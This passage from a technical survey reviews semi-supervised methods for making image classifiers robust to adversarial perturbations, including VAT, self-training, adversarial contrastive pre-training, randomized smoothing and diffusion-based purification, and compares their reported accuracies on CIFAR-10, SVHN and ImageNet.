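Carmon and colleagues concluded that VAT offers only limited benefit and that self-training is clearly better. Self-training was 6.0 points more accurate than VAT under attack, but it was also 6.5 points more accurate on clean images, so the attack lowered both networks' accuracy by about the same amount (last column). VAT therefore seems to have made the network as smooth as self-training did. Self-training's advantage was in classification, because its pseudo-labels came from a very accurate ordinary classifier.

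One explanation that Carmon and colleagues offer is consistent with this. A robust network never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its predictions are poorer targets than those of an ordinary classifier. In their experiment, VAT learned from a network that was about 83% accurate at the end of training, while self-training learned from one that was 96% accurate. With few labels, the ordinary classifier would also be weaker, and its advantage might be smaller.

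An added penalty on uncertain predictions had improved VAT's clean error in the experiments of Miyato and colleagues, but it hurt accuracy in those of Carmon and colleagues. As they raised its weight from 0 to 0.1, 0.6 and 3, the small network's accuracy under attack fell from 53.6% to 52.9%, 43.4% and 15.4%. Clean accuracy also fell, to 19.1% at the highest weight.

VAT holds the clean prediction constant in each update, but the studies disagree on whether this is necessary. Uesato and colleagues found it essential unless the unlabelled images also had fixed pseudo-labels. Without either, their network learned to give all classes equal probability on unlabelled images, and its test accuracy was close to chance. Carmon and colleagues tried VAT with and without holding the prediction constant and saw no difference, possibly because they had 50,000 labels to keep the predictions informative.

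The half a million extra images gave no protection without the adversarial cost. When Carmon and colleagues used the same pseudo-labels for ordinary training, the network had 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

SVHN includes 531,000 extra labelled images, which made it possible to compare training on pseudo-labels with training on true labels. At an attack budget of 4 levels, accuracy under attack was 75.3% with the 73,000 core images alone, 86.0% with the extra images under pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with their true labels. Only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, so this was an easy case for pseudo-labelling.

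Carmon and colleagues' experiment on label counts comes closer than Shinoda's to isolating the effect of labels. They kept between 2,000 and 32,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, moved the other images to the unlabelled set, and left the total number of images and the training settings unchanged. With 8,000 labels, self-training matched the best network trained on all 50,000 labelled images without extra data, and with 2,000 it was only about 2 points worse. However, they had selected the 500,000 web images using a classifier trained on every CIFAR-10 label, so the experiments with few labels benefited indirectly from the labels left out. They doubted that this made much difference.

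The relevance of the images mattered more. A set in which half the images were relevant still brought a noticeable gain, but a random sample of web images brought almost none. Uesato and colleagues likewise found that 32,000 selected web images were less useful than 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. With 4,000 labels, accuracy under attack was 48.6% using the web images and 54.1% using the CIFAR-10 images.

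Gains from extra data can also look larger under a weaker attack. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 web images to the full labelled CIFAR-10 set and compared the result with the same published model that Carmon and colleagues used. The improvement was 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 under a stronger attack aimed at each wrong class. Larger networks improved on the published model by up to 3.7 points under the stronger attack. Carmon and colleagues did not run that attack, and their 7-point gain might also have been smaller under it.

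### VAT under multi-step L2 attacks

These experiments all used L∞ attacks and modified VAT to suit them. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) compared VAT with other methods under a 15-step PGD attack in L2, the norm VAT was designed for. Three of VAT's inventors were among the authors. The experiments used 1,000 labels each for MNIST and SVHN and 4,000 for CIFAR-10, with the remaining training images unlabelled.

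One rival was ordinary pseudo-labelling, with no adversarial cost. The other two came from distributionally robust learning, in which the attacker has no fixed budget for each image and instead pays for distance. The loss for a labelled image is

max over x′ of [L(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂²],

so a small γ makes large changes cheap and the attack strong. The existing version used labelled images only. Najafi and colleagues extended it to unlabelled images by computing this loss for every possible label and giving most weight to the labels with the lowest loss. In effect, each image receives a soft pseudo-label that takes the attack into account. With ten classes this requires ten attacks per unlabelled image, so they also built a faster version that considers only the most plausible labels. It often did better than the full one.

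Under the L2 PGD attack, VAT had the lowest error on MNIST and the new semi-supervised method had the lowest on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 the two were about equal. The new method beat both pseudo-labelling and the label-only robust method on all three datasets. Najafi and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify.

They chose each method's training budget, or its γ, in three ways: for the lowest error on clean images, on examples from the distance-penalised attack, and on PGD examples. They do not mention using separate validation images for this. Choosing by performance under the test attack also gives better results than a defender could expect in practice, although both VAT and the new method benefited from this.

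Comparing the three rules helps to settle whether a VAT budget chosen for clean accuracy is also good for robustness. On CIFAR-10, VAT's clean error was 15.19% under all three, which suggests that the same budget was best each time. On MNIST, it was 1.30% with the budget chosen for clean images and 1.32% with the one chosen for PGD. The choice mattered more on SVHN, where the budget that was best under attack raised clean error from 5.47% to 7.01%. Tuning by clean error, as Miyato and colleagues and Shinoda did, may therefore have reduced VAT's robustness only slightly on MNIST, at least against L2 attacks.

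Differences in clean accuracy may again explain part of the ranking. With settings chosen for PGD, VAT's clean error on MNIST was 1.32%, compared with 3.58% for the new method's faster version and 5.95% for the label-only robust method. On SVHN, where VAT did worse under attack, its clean error was slightly higher than the new method's 6.74%. But on CIFAR-10, VAT's clean error was more than 3 points lower than the new method's, and the two were still about equal under attack, so the attack must have turned more of VAT's correct answers into errors.

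The MNIST result is the closest to a multi-step test of Shinoda's finding that VAT resists attacks well with 1,000 labels. It agrees with that finding, although the network was convolutional and the attack used a different norm. But the attack may have been too weak on this dataset. For the network trained with pseudo-labels, Najafi and colleagues found that larger attack budgets raised the loss much faster than the error rate, and concluded that the directions that increase one are poor at increasing the other. An attack that tries to increase the loss can therefore miss many perturbations within its budget that would cause mistakes.

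## Adversarial costs with few labels, 2020 to 2026

The best methods of 2019 trained an ordinary classifier on a few thousand labels, used it to pseudo-label the remaining images, and then ran adversarial training on all of them. With only a few hundred labels, that classifier may mislabel most images. From 2020, several groups therefore moved the adversarial cost into an earlier training stage that needs no labels. VAT is poorly suited to that stage because it compares class probabilities, which are meaningless until the network has been trained on some labels.

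### Comparing features instead of predictions

The new costs compare features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it assigns a class. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, started from contrastive learning. This makes two randomly altered views of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and trains the network to match them. Let z and z′ be the feature vectors of the two views, and z₁, z₂ and so on those of other images in the batch. The cost is

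L(z, z′) = −log [exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / (exp(s(z, z′)/τ) + Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ))],

where s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5, the two views have a similarity of 0.9, and two other images each have a similarity of 0.1 to the first view. The cost is then 0.34. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.3 and raises one of the others to 0.7, the cost rises to 1.36, and the network now matches the view to the wrong image.

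Kim and colleagues use PGD to find such a change δ within an L∞ budget. They then train the network to match the attacked view as well. Writing v and v′ for the two views, their cost is

L(v, {v′, v + δ}) + λ L(v + δ, v′),

where the braces mean that both views count as correct matches, and λ is a weight.

VAT's divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so VAT needs power iteration. The contrastive cost compares two different views, whose features are almost never identical, so it has a usable gradient from the start and PGD can follow it directly. Giving every image the same features minimizes a pure consistency cost. The other images in the batch prevent this in contrastive training, while VAT relies on the labelled loss to prevent it.

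Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, kept a clean pair of views alongside an attacked pair. Their cost is

L(v, v′) + L(v + δ, v′ + δ′),

with five PGD steps to find δ and δ′. Both pairs go through the same network, except that each has its own batch normalisation. When the two pairs shared it, accuracy under PGD after fine-tuning fell from 52.82% to 40.10%.

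Most of the gain in robustness came from the attacked pair. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on all the CIFAR-10 labels with adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD was 49.36% from random starting weights and 49.97% after contrastive pre-training without attacks, so learning features that stay the same under crops and colour changes added almost no protection. Pre-training with both the ordinary and the attacked pair raised accuracy to 52.82%.

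Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, pointed out that attackers alter whole images, whereas the earlier methods had attacked crops. They used four views in one cost,

max over δ of L(v, v′, x + δ, x_h),

where x is the whole image and x_h contains only its fine detail. They also clustered the images and used the clusters as pseudo-labels, so that the features would separate something like classes. With an ordinary linear classifier on top, this improved on earlier label-free pre-training by 3.44 points on CIFAR-10. The test was AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes one without gradients.

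Self-supervision seems to be most useful in pre-training. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) found that self-supervised pre-training helped later adversarial training, but adding a self-supervised loss to the adversarial training did not help.

### Five hundred labels on CIFAR-10

Jiang and colleagues then tested their pre-training with few labels, in three steps:

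1. Pre-train a network on all the images with the adversarial contrastive cost.
2. Starting from its weights, train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to pseudo-label the rest.
3. Starting from the pre-trained weights again, run adversarial training on all the images with their labels and pseudo-labels.

The last step includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions for clean and attacked images. This penalty is VAT's cost with a longer search.

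They compared this with Uesato's combined method, which has no pre-training, and with *Selfie*, a pre-training task about how the patches of an image fit together. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already used such tasks for robust pre-training. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the labels covers 500 images.

| Pre-training | Clean, 1% | PGD, 1% | Clean, 10% | PGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
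| None | 41.88% | 30.46% | 70.79% | 50.43% |
| *Selfie* | 53.54% | 37.75% | 72.16% | 50.37% |
| Adversarial contrastive | 75.66% | 50.67% | 76.66% | 51.09% |

Contrastive pre-training raised accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels, and by 20 points with 1%. With 1% of the labels, the pre-trained network was slightly more accurate under attack than a network trained from random weights on every label (49.36%).

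Nearly all of that gain came from better classification of clean images. With 1% of the labels, the network without pre-training kept 73% of its correct answers under attack, and the pre-trained one kept 67%. These shares are not strictly comparable, because a weak classifier gets mostly easy images right, and these may also be harder to attack. The gain in classification is explained by the pseudo-labels, which were 86.73% correct after contrastive pre-training and 37.67% correct without it.

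Contrastive learning without attacks might have produced equally good pseudo-labels, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it with few labels. The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, since Uesato's group had reached 52% accuracy with a classifier trained on 500 images. The experiment is strong evidence that better pseudo-labels rescue adversarial training when labels are very scarce, but weaker evidence that the pre-training has to be adversarial.

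### Robust features without any labels

Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, trained the whole feature extractor without labels and used the labels only for a linear classifier on top. Their method, BYORL, needs no comparison with other images. It uses two networks, one that learns and a target network whose weights are a slow moving average of the first one's. Let f(v) be the learning network's output for one view and h(v′) the target network's output for the other. The cost is

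2 − 2 min over δ of cos(f(v + δ), h(v′)),

so the attack makes the two outputs as different as possible and training pulls them back together. After each update, the target weights move slightly towards the learning network's weights.

VAT also treats its target as a constant, but the target is the same network's prediction for the clean image. Gowal and colleagues considered adding a comparison with this kind of target to their cost. They found that it made the network more likely to collapse to a constant output, which attacks cannot change but is useless for classification.

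The search for δ also had to be much longer than VAT's. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 levels.

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy under strong attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05% | 85.26% |
| 10 | 37.88% | 81.44% |
| 20 | 42.58% | 80.29% |
| 40 | 43.41% | 79.60% |

Gowal and colleagues attribute the failure at five steps to gradient masking, and they found this kind of training more prone to it than ordinary adversarial training. But five steps can be enough. An adversarially trained linear classifier reached 44.22% accuracy under PGD using Jiang's features, which were trained with five steps. The two studies used different costs and test attacks, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Neither result gives much reason to rely on training with a single step.

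On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues kept the feature extractor fixed and varied only the share of labels available to the linear classifier. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 4 levels or an L2 budget of about 0.5. The last column for each norm shows the share of correct answers that remained correct under attack.

| Labels | Clean, L∞ | Attacked, L∞ | Surviving | Clean, L2 | Attacked, L2 | Surviving |
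|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.07% | 31.57% | 67% | 55.06% | 51.00% | 93% |
| 10% | 62.39% | 41.58% | 67% | 66.39% | 61.90% | 93% |
| 100% | 65.14% | 45.44% | 70% | 69.64% | 65.48% | 94% |

A hundredfold increase in labels raised accuracy under the L∞ attack by 14 points, but the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack hardly changed. This is the clearest support so far for splitting robust error into a part that needs labels and a part that doesn't. The final linear classifier did not need adversarial training. With 1% of the labels, it reached 31.99% accuracy under attack with ordinary training and 31.57% with adversarial training.

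The number of labels mattered even less on CIFAR-10. With 500,000 extra web images and an L2 budget of about 0.5, accuracy under attack was 75.50% with 500 labels and 77.61% with all 50,000. The previous best, which used every label, was 72.91%. However, Carmon and colleagues had selected those web images using every CIFAR-10 label. Without the web images, accuracy under attack with 500 labels was 65.43%, below the previous best of 69.24% with every label.

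The L∞ attack was harder to resist. BYORL, whose cost ignores classes, was up to twice as accurate as pseudo-labelling when labels were very scarce, but a few points worse when they were plentiful. With all the labels and the web images, it reached 52.75% accuracy. Robust self-training had reached 62.5% in 2019 with the same images, though under a weaker attack.

### Fast-gradient accuracy with 4,000 labels

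Of the studies since 2020 that bear on label counts, one also gives results for a fast-gradient attack. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, returned to pseudo-labels and combined them with both VAT's divergence and a contrastive term. Their method, WSCAT, minimises

CE(x, y) + λ max over x′ of [D(x, x′) + β C(x′)],

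where CE is the ordinary loss with the label or pseudo-label y, D is the KL divergence between the predictions for the clean and attacked images, and λ and β are weights. C is large when the features of the attacked image are unlike those of other images that the network currently puts in the same class as x.

The reason for C is that an attack may disturb only some of the fragile features the network relies on. If colour and size both happen to predict a digit's class, the network can still use size after an attack that alters only colour. Pushing the attacked image away from the whole class should disturb more of these features. The search takes ten PGD steps within an L∞ budget of 8 levels, whereas VAT takes one step in L2.

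The pseudo-labels come from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method that trains a network to agree with a moving average of its earlier versions. It does not search for adversarial changes. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and 46,000 unlabelled images, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labels only | 78.85% | 4.37% | 0.00% |
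| Mean Teacher | 87.97% | 43.56% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES), labels only | 58.95% | 30.15% | 25.44% |
| WSCAT, labels only | 62.82% | 36.12% | 30.00% |
| Robust self-training | 73.22% | 49.39% | 42.94% |
| WSCAT | 80.93% | 59.62% | 52.23% |

Accuracy under FGSM can overstate robustness. Mean Teacher raised FGSM accuracy from 4% to 44%, more than adversarial training on the labelled images did, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

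Adding labels can also make a network seem more robust than it is. Zhang, Wu and Yang also trained an ordinary network of the same design on all 50,000 labels, and its accuracy under FGSM was 43.34%, ten times the accuracy with 4,000 labels. Carmon and colleagues found that a network with similar training and even more data had zero accuracy under PGD. So the rise in FGSM accuracy that the 2017 test used to measure the benefit of labels can occur in networks with no real robustness.

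For networks trained on multi-step attacks, FGSM accuracy was a much better guide to robustness against stronger attacks. Unlabelled images raised WSCAT's accuracy by 23.5 points under FGSM and 22.2 under AutoAttack. The version without unlabelled images reached 61.42% under FGSM when trained with all the labels, so the unlabelled images gave about 93% of the gain that labelling them would have brought. Uesato's 2019 results imply almost the same share.

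It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to the new contrastive term. WSCAT beat robust self-training by 9.3 points under AutoAttack. When Zhang, Wu and Yang took the pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier instead of Mean Teacher, WSCAT's accuracy fell to 48.00%, so better pseudo-labels account for 4.2 of those points. Replacing the contrastive term with each of two simpler versions lowered accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.5 points. As in Jiang's experiment, much of the improvement came from labelling the images better before adversarial training began.

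The advantage also held on harder data, though accuracy was low. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, WSCAT with 10,000 labels reached 21.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 13.08% for the version trained only on labeled data. On small ImageNet photographs in 100 classes, WSCAT reached 7.27%, compared with 1.40% for TRADES trained only on labeled data.

### Generated images and smaller unlabelled sets

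Unlabelled images need not be real photographs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new images that resemble its training set, and it can do so without labels. An ordinary classifier then pseudo-labels the generated images, and adversarial training uses them like any others. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, write the cost as

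γ × (average attacked loss on labelled images) + (1 − γ) × (average attacked loss on pseudo-labelled images),

where γ sets the balance. Unlike VAT's targets, the pseudo-labels stay fixed throughout the training.

Generated images improved robustness about as much as images collected from the web. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Ghosh and colleagues used all 50,000 labels and an L∞ budget of about 8 levels. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.2% with no extra images, 58.6% with 500,000 web images and 58.4% with a million generated ones. Web images raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%, while generated images raised it to 85.7%.

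Larger generated sets can give better results. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 method that reached about 65% with a much larger network and 100 million generated images. That is no longer the record, and they note that the leading method on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses a few hundred million. Their own generator would take 16 days to produce 100 million images on one processor.

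They therefore looked for a small subset that would do nearly as well. Images near the decision boundary should be the most useful, because small changes can most easily alter their predicted class. The selection works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, and compute its features for every unlabelled image.
2. Group the features into clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to its nearest cluster centre.
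3. For each image, subtract the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest. A small difference suggests that the image is close to a boundary.
4. Keep the images with the smallest differences, and add some at random so that the network does not overfit to the boundary.

| Extra CIFAR-10 images | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 49.2% | 10.7 hours |
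| Web, random 20% | 87.1% | 54.2% | 14.3 hours |
| Web, selected 20% | 88.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 hours |
| Web, all | 89.7% | 58.6% | 28.5 hours |
| Generated, selected 20% | 85.5% | 57.2% | 15.3 hours |
| Generated, all | 85.7% | 58.4% | 57.1 hours |

Using a selected fifth of the web images worked almost as well as using all of them, and clearly better than using a random fifth. On SVHN, a selected tenth gave about the same accuracy under AutoAttack as the full set (75.2% compared with 75.3%).

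Training took less time because Ghosh and colleagues stopped it after 100 epochs instead of 200 or 400. The smaller dataset did not make each epoch faster, because they count an epoch as 50,000 images whatever the dataset's size. For web images, stopping early worked almost as well without selection. Training on all of them for 100 epochs gave 57.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 0.2 points below training on the selected fifth. For generated images the gap was larger, at 1.3 points. With a different learning-rate schedule, training on all the images reached 59.8% and 59.9%, so selection was two to three points less accurate than the best available training on all the images.

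In a second version, they adjusted the diffusion model to generate images near the boundary directly, instead of generating a million images and discarding most of them. This reduced the total time, including generation, from 61.0 hours to 15.7, but accuracy under PGD fell from 61.8% to 60.2%.

### The gain over labels alone

Ghosh and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 labels, and their results look very different from Gowal's. They trained each network on the labelled images plus 50,000 selected web images.

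| Labels | Clean | PGD | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.9% | 39.8% | 48% |
| 5,000 | 85.0% | 42.4% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 87.2% | 48.3% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 86.2% | 58.2% | 68% |

Here clean accuracy hardly changed, but the share of correct answers that survived the attack rose by 20 points. This is probably because Ghosh and colleagues did not keep the other CIFAR-10 images as unlabelled data, so the network with 500 labels trained on only 500 CIFAR-10 images, while the one with 50,000 labels trained on all 50,000. In Gowal's experiment, the feature extractor trained on the same images whatever the number of labels. Together, the two experiments suggest that smoothness depends on how many relevant images a network trains on, labelled or not, so an experiment that adds labels by adding images will overstate what the labels contribute.

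For a fixed set of images, the gain over training on labels alone should shrink as more images are labelled, because fewer remain unlabelled. The ImageNet results fit this. With 1% of the labels, BYORL reached 31.57% accuracy under attack, while Gowal and colleagues cite a clean accuracy of 25.4% for ordinary training. Adversarial training on those labels alone would probably have scored much lower than 25.4% under attack, so BYORL's gain was at least 6 points and probably far more. With all the labels, BYORL reached 45.44% under attack, which was 5.7 points above classical adversarial training, though the latter was tested against a weaker attack, and 1.6 points below the best supervised result.

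The gain can persist if new images are added. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, web images still added 9.4 points under AutoAttack when every CIFAR-10 label was used. How the gain declines as labels increase is uncertain, because none of these studies trained a robust labels-only network at both 1% and 10% of the labels. Zhai's group found a slightly larger gain with 10,000 labels than with 5,000, so the gain could rise at first, as pseudo-labels improve, before it falls.

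### Compute, shifted data and clean accuracy

Training without labels takes a lot of computation. BYORL computes 40 attack gradients for each view of an image, while VAT computes one per image, and BYORL runs through the data 1,000 times. On CIFAR-10, this took Gowal and colleagues 19 hours on 32 specialised processor cores, or three days for the larger network. WSCAT uses less computation and took about as long per epoch as robust self-training, but it also needs pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher.

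Unlabelled images from a different source are a risk for any method that relies on pseudo-labels. *C-Score* (2026), which concerns semi-supervised learning without attacks, warns that a network's confidence can then become an unreliable sign that its pseudo-labels are right. Ghosh and colleagues tested a realistic case, with 852 labelled chest X-rays from one collection and several thousand unlabelled ones from another. Accuracy under attack was 56% with a selected tenth of the unlabelled images and 58% with all of them. The labelled set has two equally common classes, so guessing would give 50%, and these results give little support for using the method in medicine.

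Robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy, even with good pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labels, WSCAT's clean accuracy was 7 points below that of Mean Teacher, which had supplied its pseudo-labels. Jiang's pre-trained features show the same trade-off within a single network. An ordinary linear classifier on these features had 91.02% accuracy on clean images and 0.20% under attack when the network used its batch normalisation for clean images. With the batch normalisation for attacked images, the figures were 79.76% and 30.31%.

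## Denoising and noise training, 2019 to 2026

While adversarial costs grew stronger, denoising developed in three roles. It can be a training cost, as in the ladder network, but on its own this gives almost no protection against multi-step attacks. It can also clean each image before classification, as in Gu and Rigazio's first defence, but this protects much less than early tests suggested. In its third role, since 2019, it has been part of a procedure that proves that no change within a given L2 distance can alter a prediction. These proofs have held, but only for small distances.

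### A majority vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned any classifier f into a new classifier g that takes a vote. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning class to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

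R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as sevens and the other 10% as ones. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. If f classifies 99% of the copies as sevens, R rises to 0.58.

The guarantee works because an attacker can move only the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the vote can shift, whatever f is. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. For that classifier, the winning share falls from p_A to

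Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the 90% example, a change of length 0.2 can reduce the share to 68% at worst, and reducing it to 50% takes a change of at least 0.32.

Training with noise gives no such guarantee because it controls only an average. A network can classify 99% of the noisy copies of an image correctly and still be wrong at particular points nearby, and an attacker looks for those points. The vote depends on the average itself, so a few bad points hardly affect it. An ordinary network misclassifies most heavily noised images, which makes p_A low, so Cohen and colleagues still trained f on noisy images. If f is linear, voting changes none of its answers, and R is the distance to the decision boundary.

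No one can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certificate is statistical:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 more, and compute a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the limit is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

Certifying a prediction took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, though g then abstained on 12% of images.

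Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius at least that large. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3 it was 12%, and the noise needed for that radius reduced clean accuracy to 44%.

These radii are small for images with about 150,000 colour values. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by a third of one grey level. An FGSM attack of 4 levels is about 12 times as long, so the certificate does not cover it. The earlier argument about random directions also applies to the vote. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97 on such an image, but it yields certified radii of less than 1.

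The same calculation applies to the MNIST attacks in Shinoda's 2017 test. With the ladder network's usual noise (σ = 0.3), a classifier that was right on 84% of noisy copies could certify a radius of 0.3 by voting, which would rule out any success for the two weak attacks, L1 and L2. Voting could not rule out success for the strong L∞ attack, which can reach a length of 8.4, or 28σ, because the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is about 3.8σ.

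### Denoising before the vote

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, made the vote work for existing classifiers trained without noise by putting a denoiser in front of the classifier and treating the pair as f. This denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defence itself has added, whereas Gu and Rigazio's had to remove the attack. If it removes the noise badly, p_A falls and the certificate shrinks but remains valid.

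Training the denoiser requires no labels. One of its two costs is the squared error between the clean and denoised images. The other penalises differences between the classes the classifier assigns to the two images. Like VAT, the second cost uses the classifier's own prediction as the target, but the noise is random rather than adversarial. It gave better certificates than squared error on CIFAR-10 when Salman and colleagues had full access to the classifier. On ImageNet, adding a denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52% in the same comparison, so denoising was convenient but still less effective than noise training.

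Better denoisers reversed that order. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser, since such models learn to remove noise of many different strengths. A diffusion model shrinks the image slightly as it adds noise, multiplying it by √α and adding noise of variance 1 − α. To match the noise used in the vote, one chooses the step at which

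(1 − α)/α = σ²

and multiplies the noisy image by √α. The model then estimates the clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels it. The ImageNet diffusion model had trained without class labels, and neither model needed any retraining.

Carlini and colleagues denoised each image in a single pass, although a diffusion model normally generates images over many steps. Classifiers were more accurate on the single-pass estimates, probably because the first pass already has all the available information about the original, while later passes add new noise and invented detail. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also warns that errors build up over repeated denoising steps.

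The vote can also use a network trained to denoise, whose decoder is then discarded, as in the ladder network. In *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022) hid three quarters of each image, added Gaussian noise to the rest, and trained an encoder and decoder to restore the original without labels. They then fine-tuned only the encoder on labelled images with added noise.

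| Method on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoising pre-training (Wu and colleagues) | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

The networks differ greatly in size and design, so the table does not isolate the effect of denoising. A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to isolating it. They froze two encoders of the same design and put a linear classifier on each. One encoder had been trained to restore hidden patches, and the other to restore hidden patches and remove noise. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 13.3% without the denoising task and 45.3% with it. Accuracy of the vote with no required radius rose from 32.5% to 58.7%, so better classification of noisy images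 explains part of the gain. The share of correct answers that were also certified at a radius of 0.5 rose too, from 41% to 77%.

This is the best evidence that a denoising cost makes features more stable under random noise. The vote is needed to turn that stability into protection from attacks. Wu and colleagues did not attack the encoder without the vote.

Carmon and colleagues found that training on 500,000 pseudo-labelled web images also improved the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 5 points. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) used the same images and pseudo-labelling method while attacking the smoothed classifier during training.

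### Purification without a guarantee

A diffusion model can also clean an attacked image without any vote. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds noise to the image, removes the noise over many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer. But noise also erases the content that identifies the class, so the amount must be large enough to mask the attack but small enough to leave the object recognisable.

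The evidence for DiffPure comes from testing it against attacks, because the theorem does not guarantee that any particular image comes back with its correct class. An attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. On CIFAR-10, they reported accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained networks they compared it with.

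In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that the adjoint gradients were too inaccurate to give a strong attack. They replaced the long denoising chain with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and computed gradients through it directly. They also averaged each gradient over 20 draws of the noise so that the attack did not depend on a single draw. With an L∞ budget of 8 levels, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. A similar purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, and DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to zero.

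DiffPure had kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, normally the stricter test. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for defences that use randomness. *ADBM* (2024) also argues that the original tests of DiffPure were insufficient, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists DiffPure's accuracy as 42.2%. Carmon's group reached a much higher 62.5% in 2019 by adversarial training with pseudo-labels, although the attacks differ. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty of testing to the models' internal randomness and the computation that full gradients require.

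Some earlier tests computed gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, which takes less computation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut is nearly right for a blur filter, which hardly alters a clean image, but fails for a diffusion purifier, which makes substantial changes even to clean images. The same study found that purification rarely returns an attacked image to its original and more often weakens the attack or changes its direction. This is evidence against the older view that a denoiser moves attacked images straight back to the data.

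Testing has become much more demanding. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purification method, tests it with 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image where FGM needs one. *TARO* (2026) reports a test that goes beyond norm-bounded attacks, using smooth, low-frequency changes that are designed to look natural and are hard to separate from the image with a denoiser. In that test, a DiffPure variant and single-pass denoising both had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while two newer purifiers kept 85% and 90%. Because DiffPure's figures fell so far, those two results deserve some caution until other groups have attacked the same defences.

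### Auxiliary tasks and reconstruction as training costs

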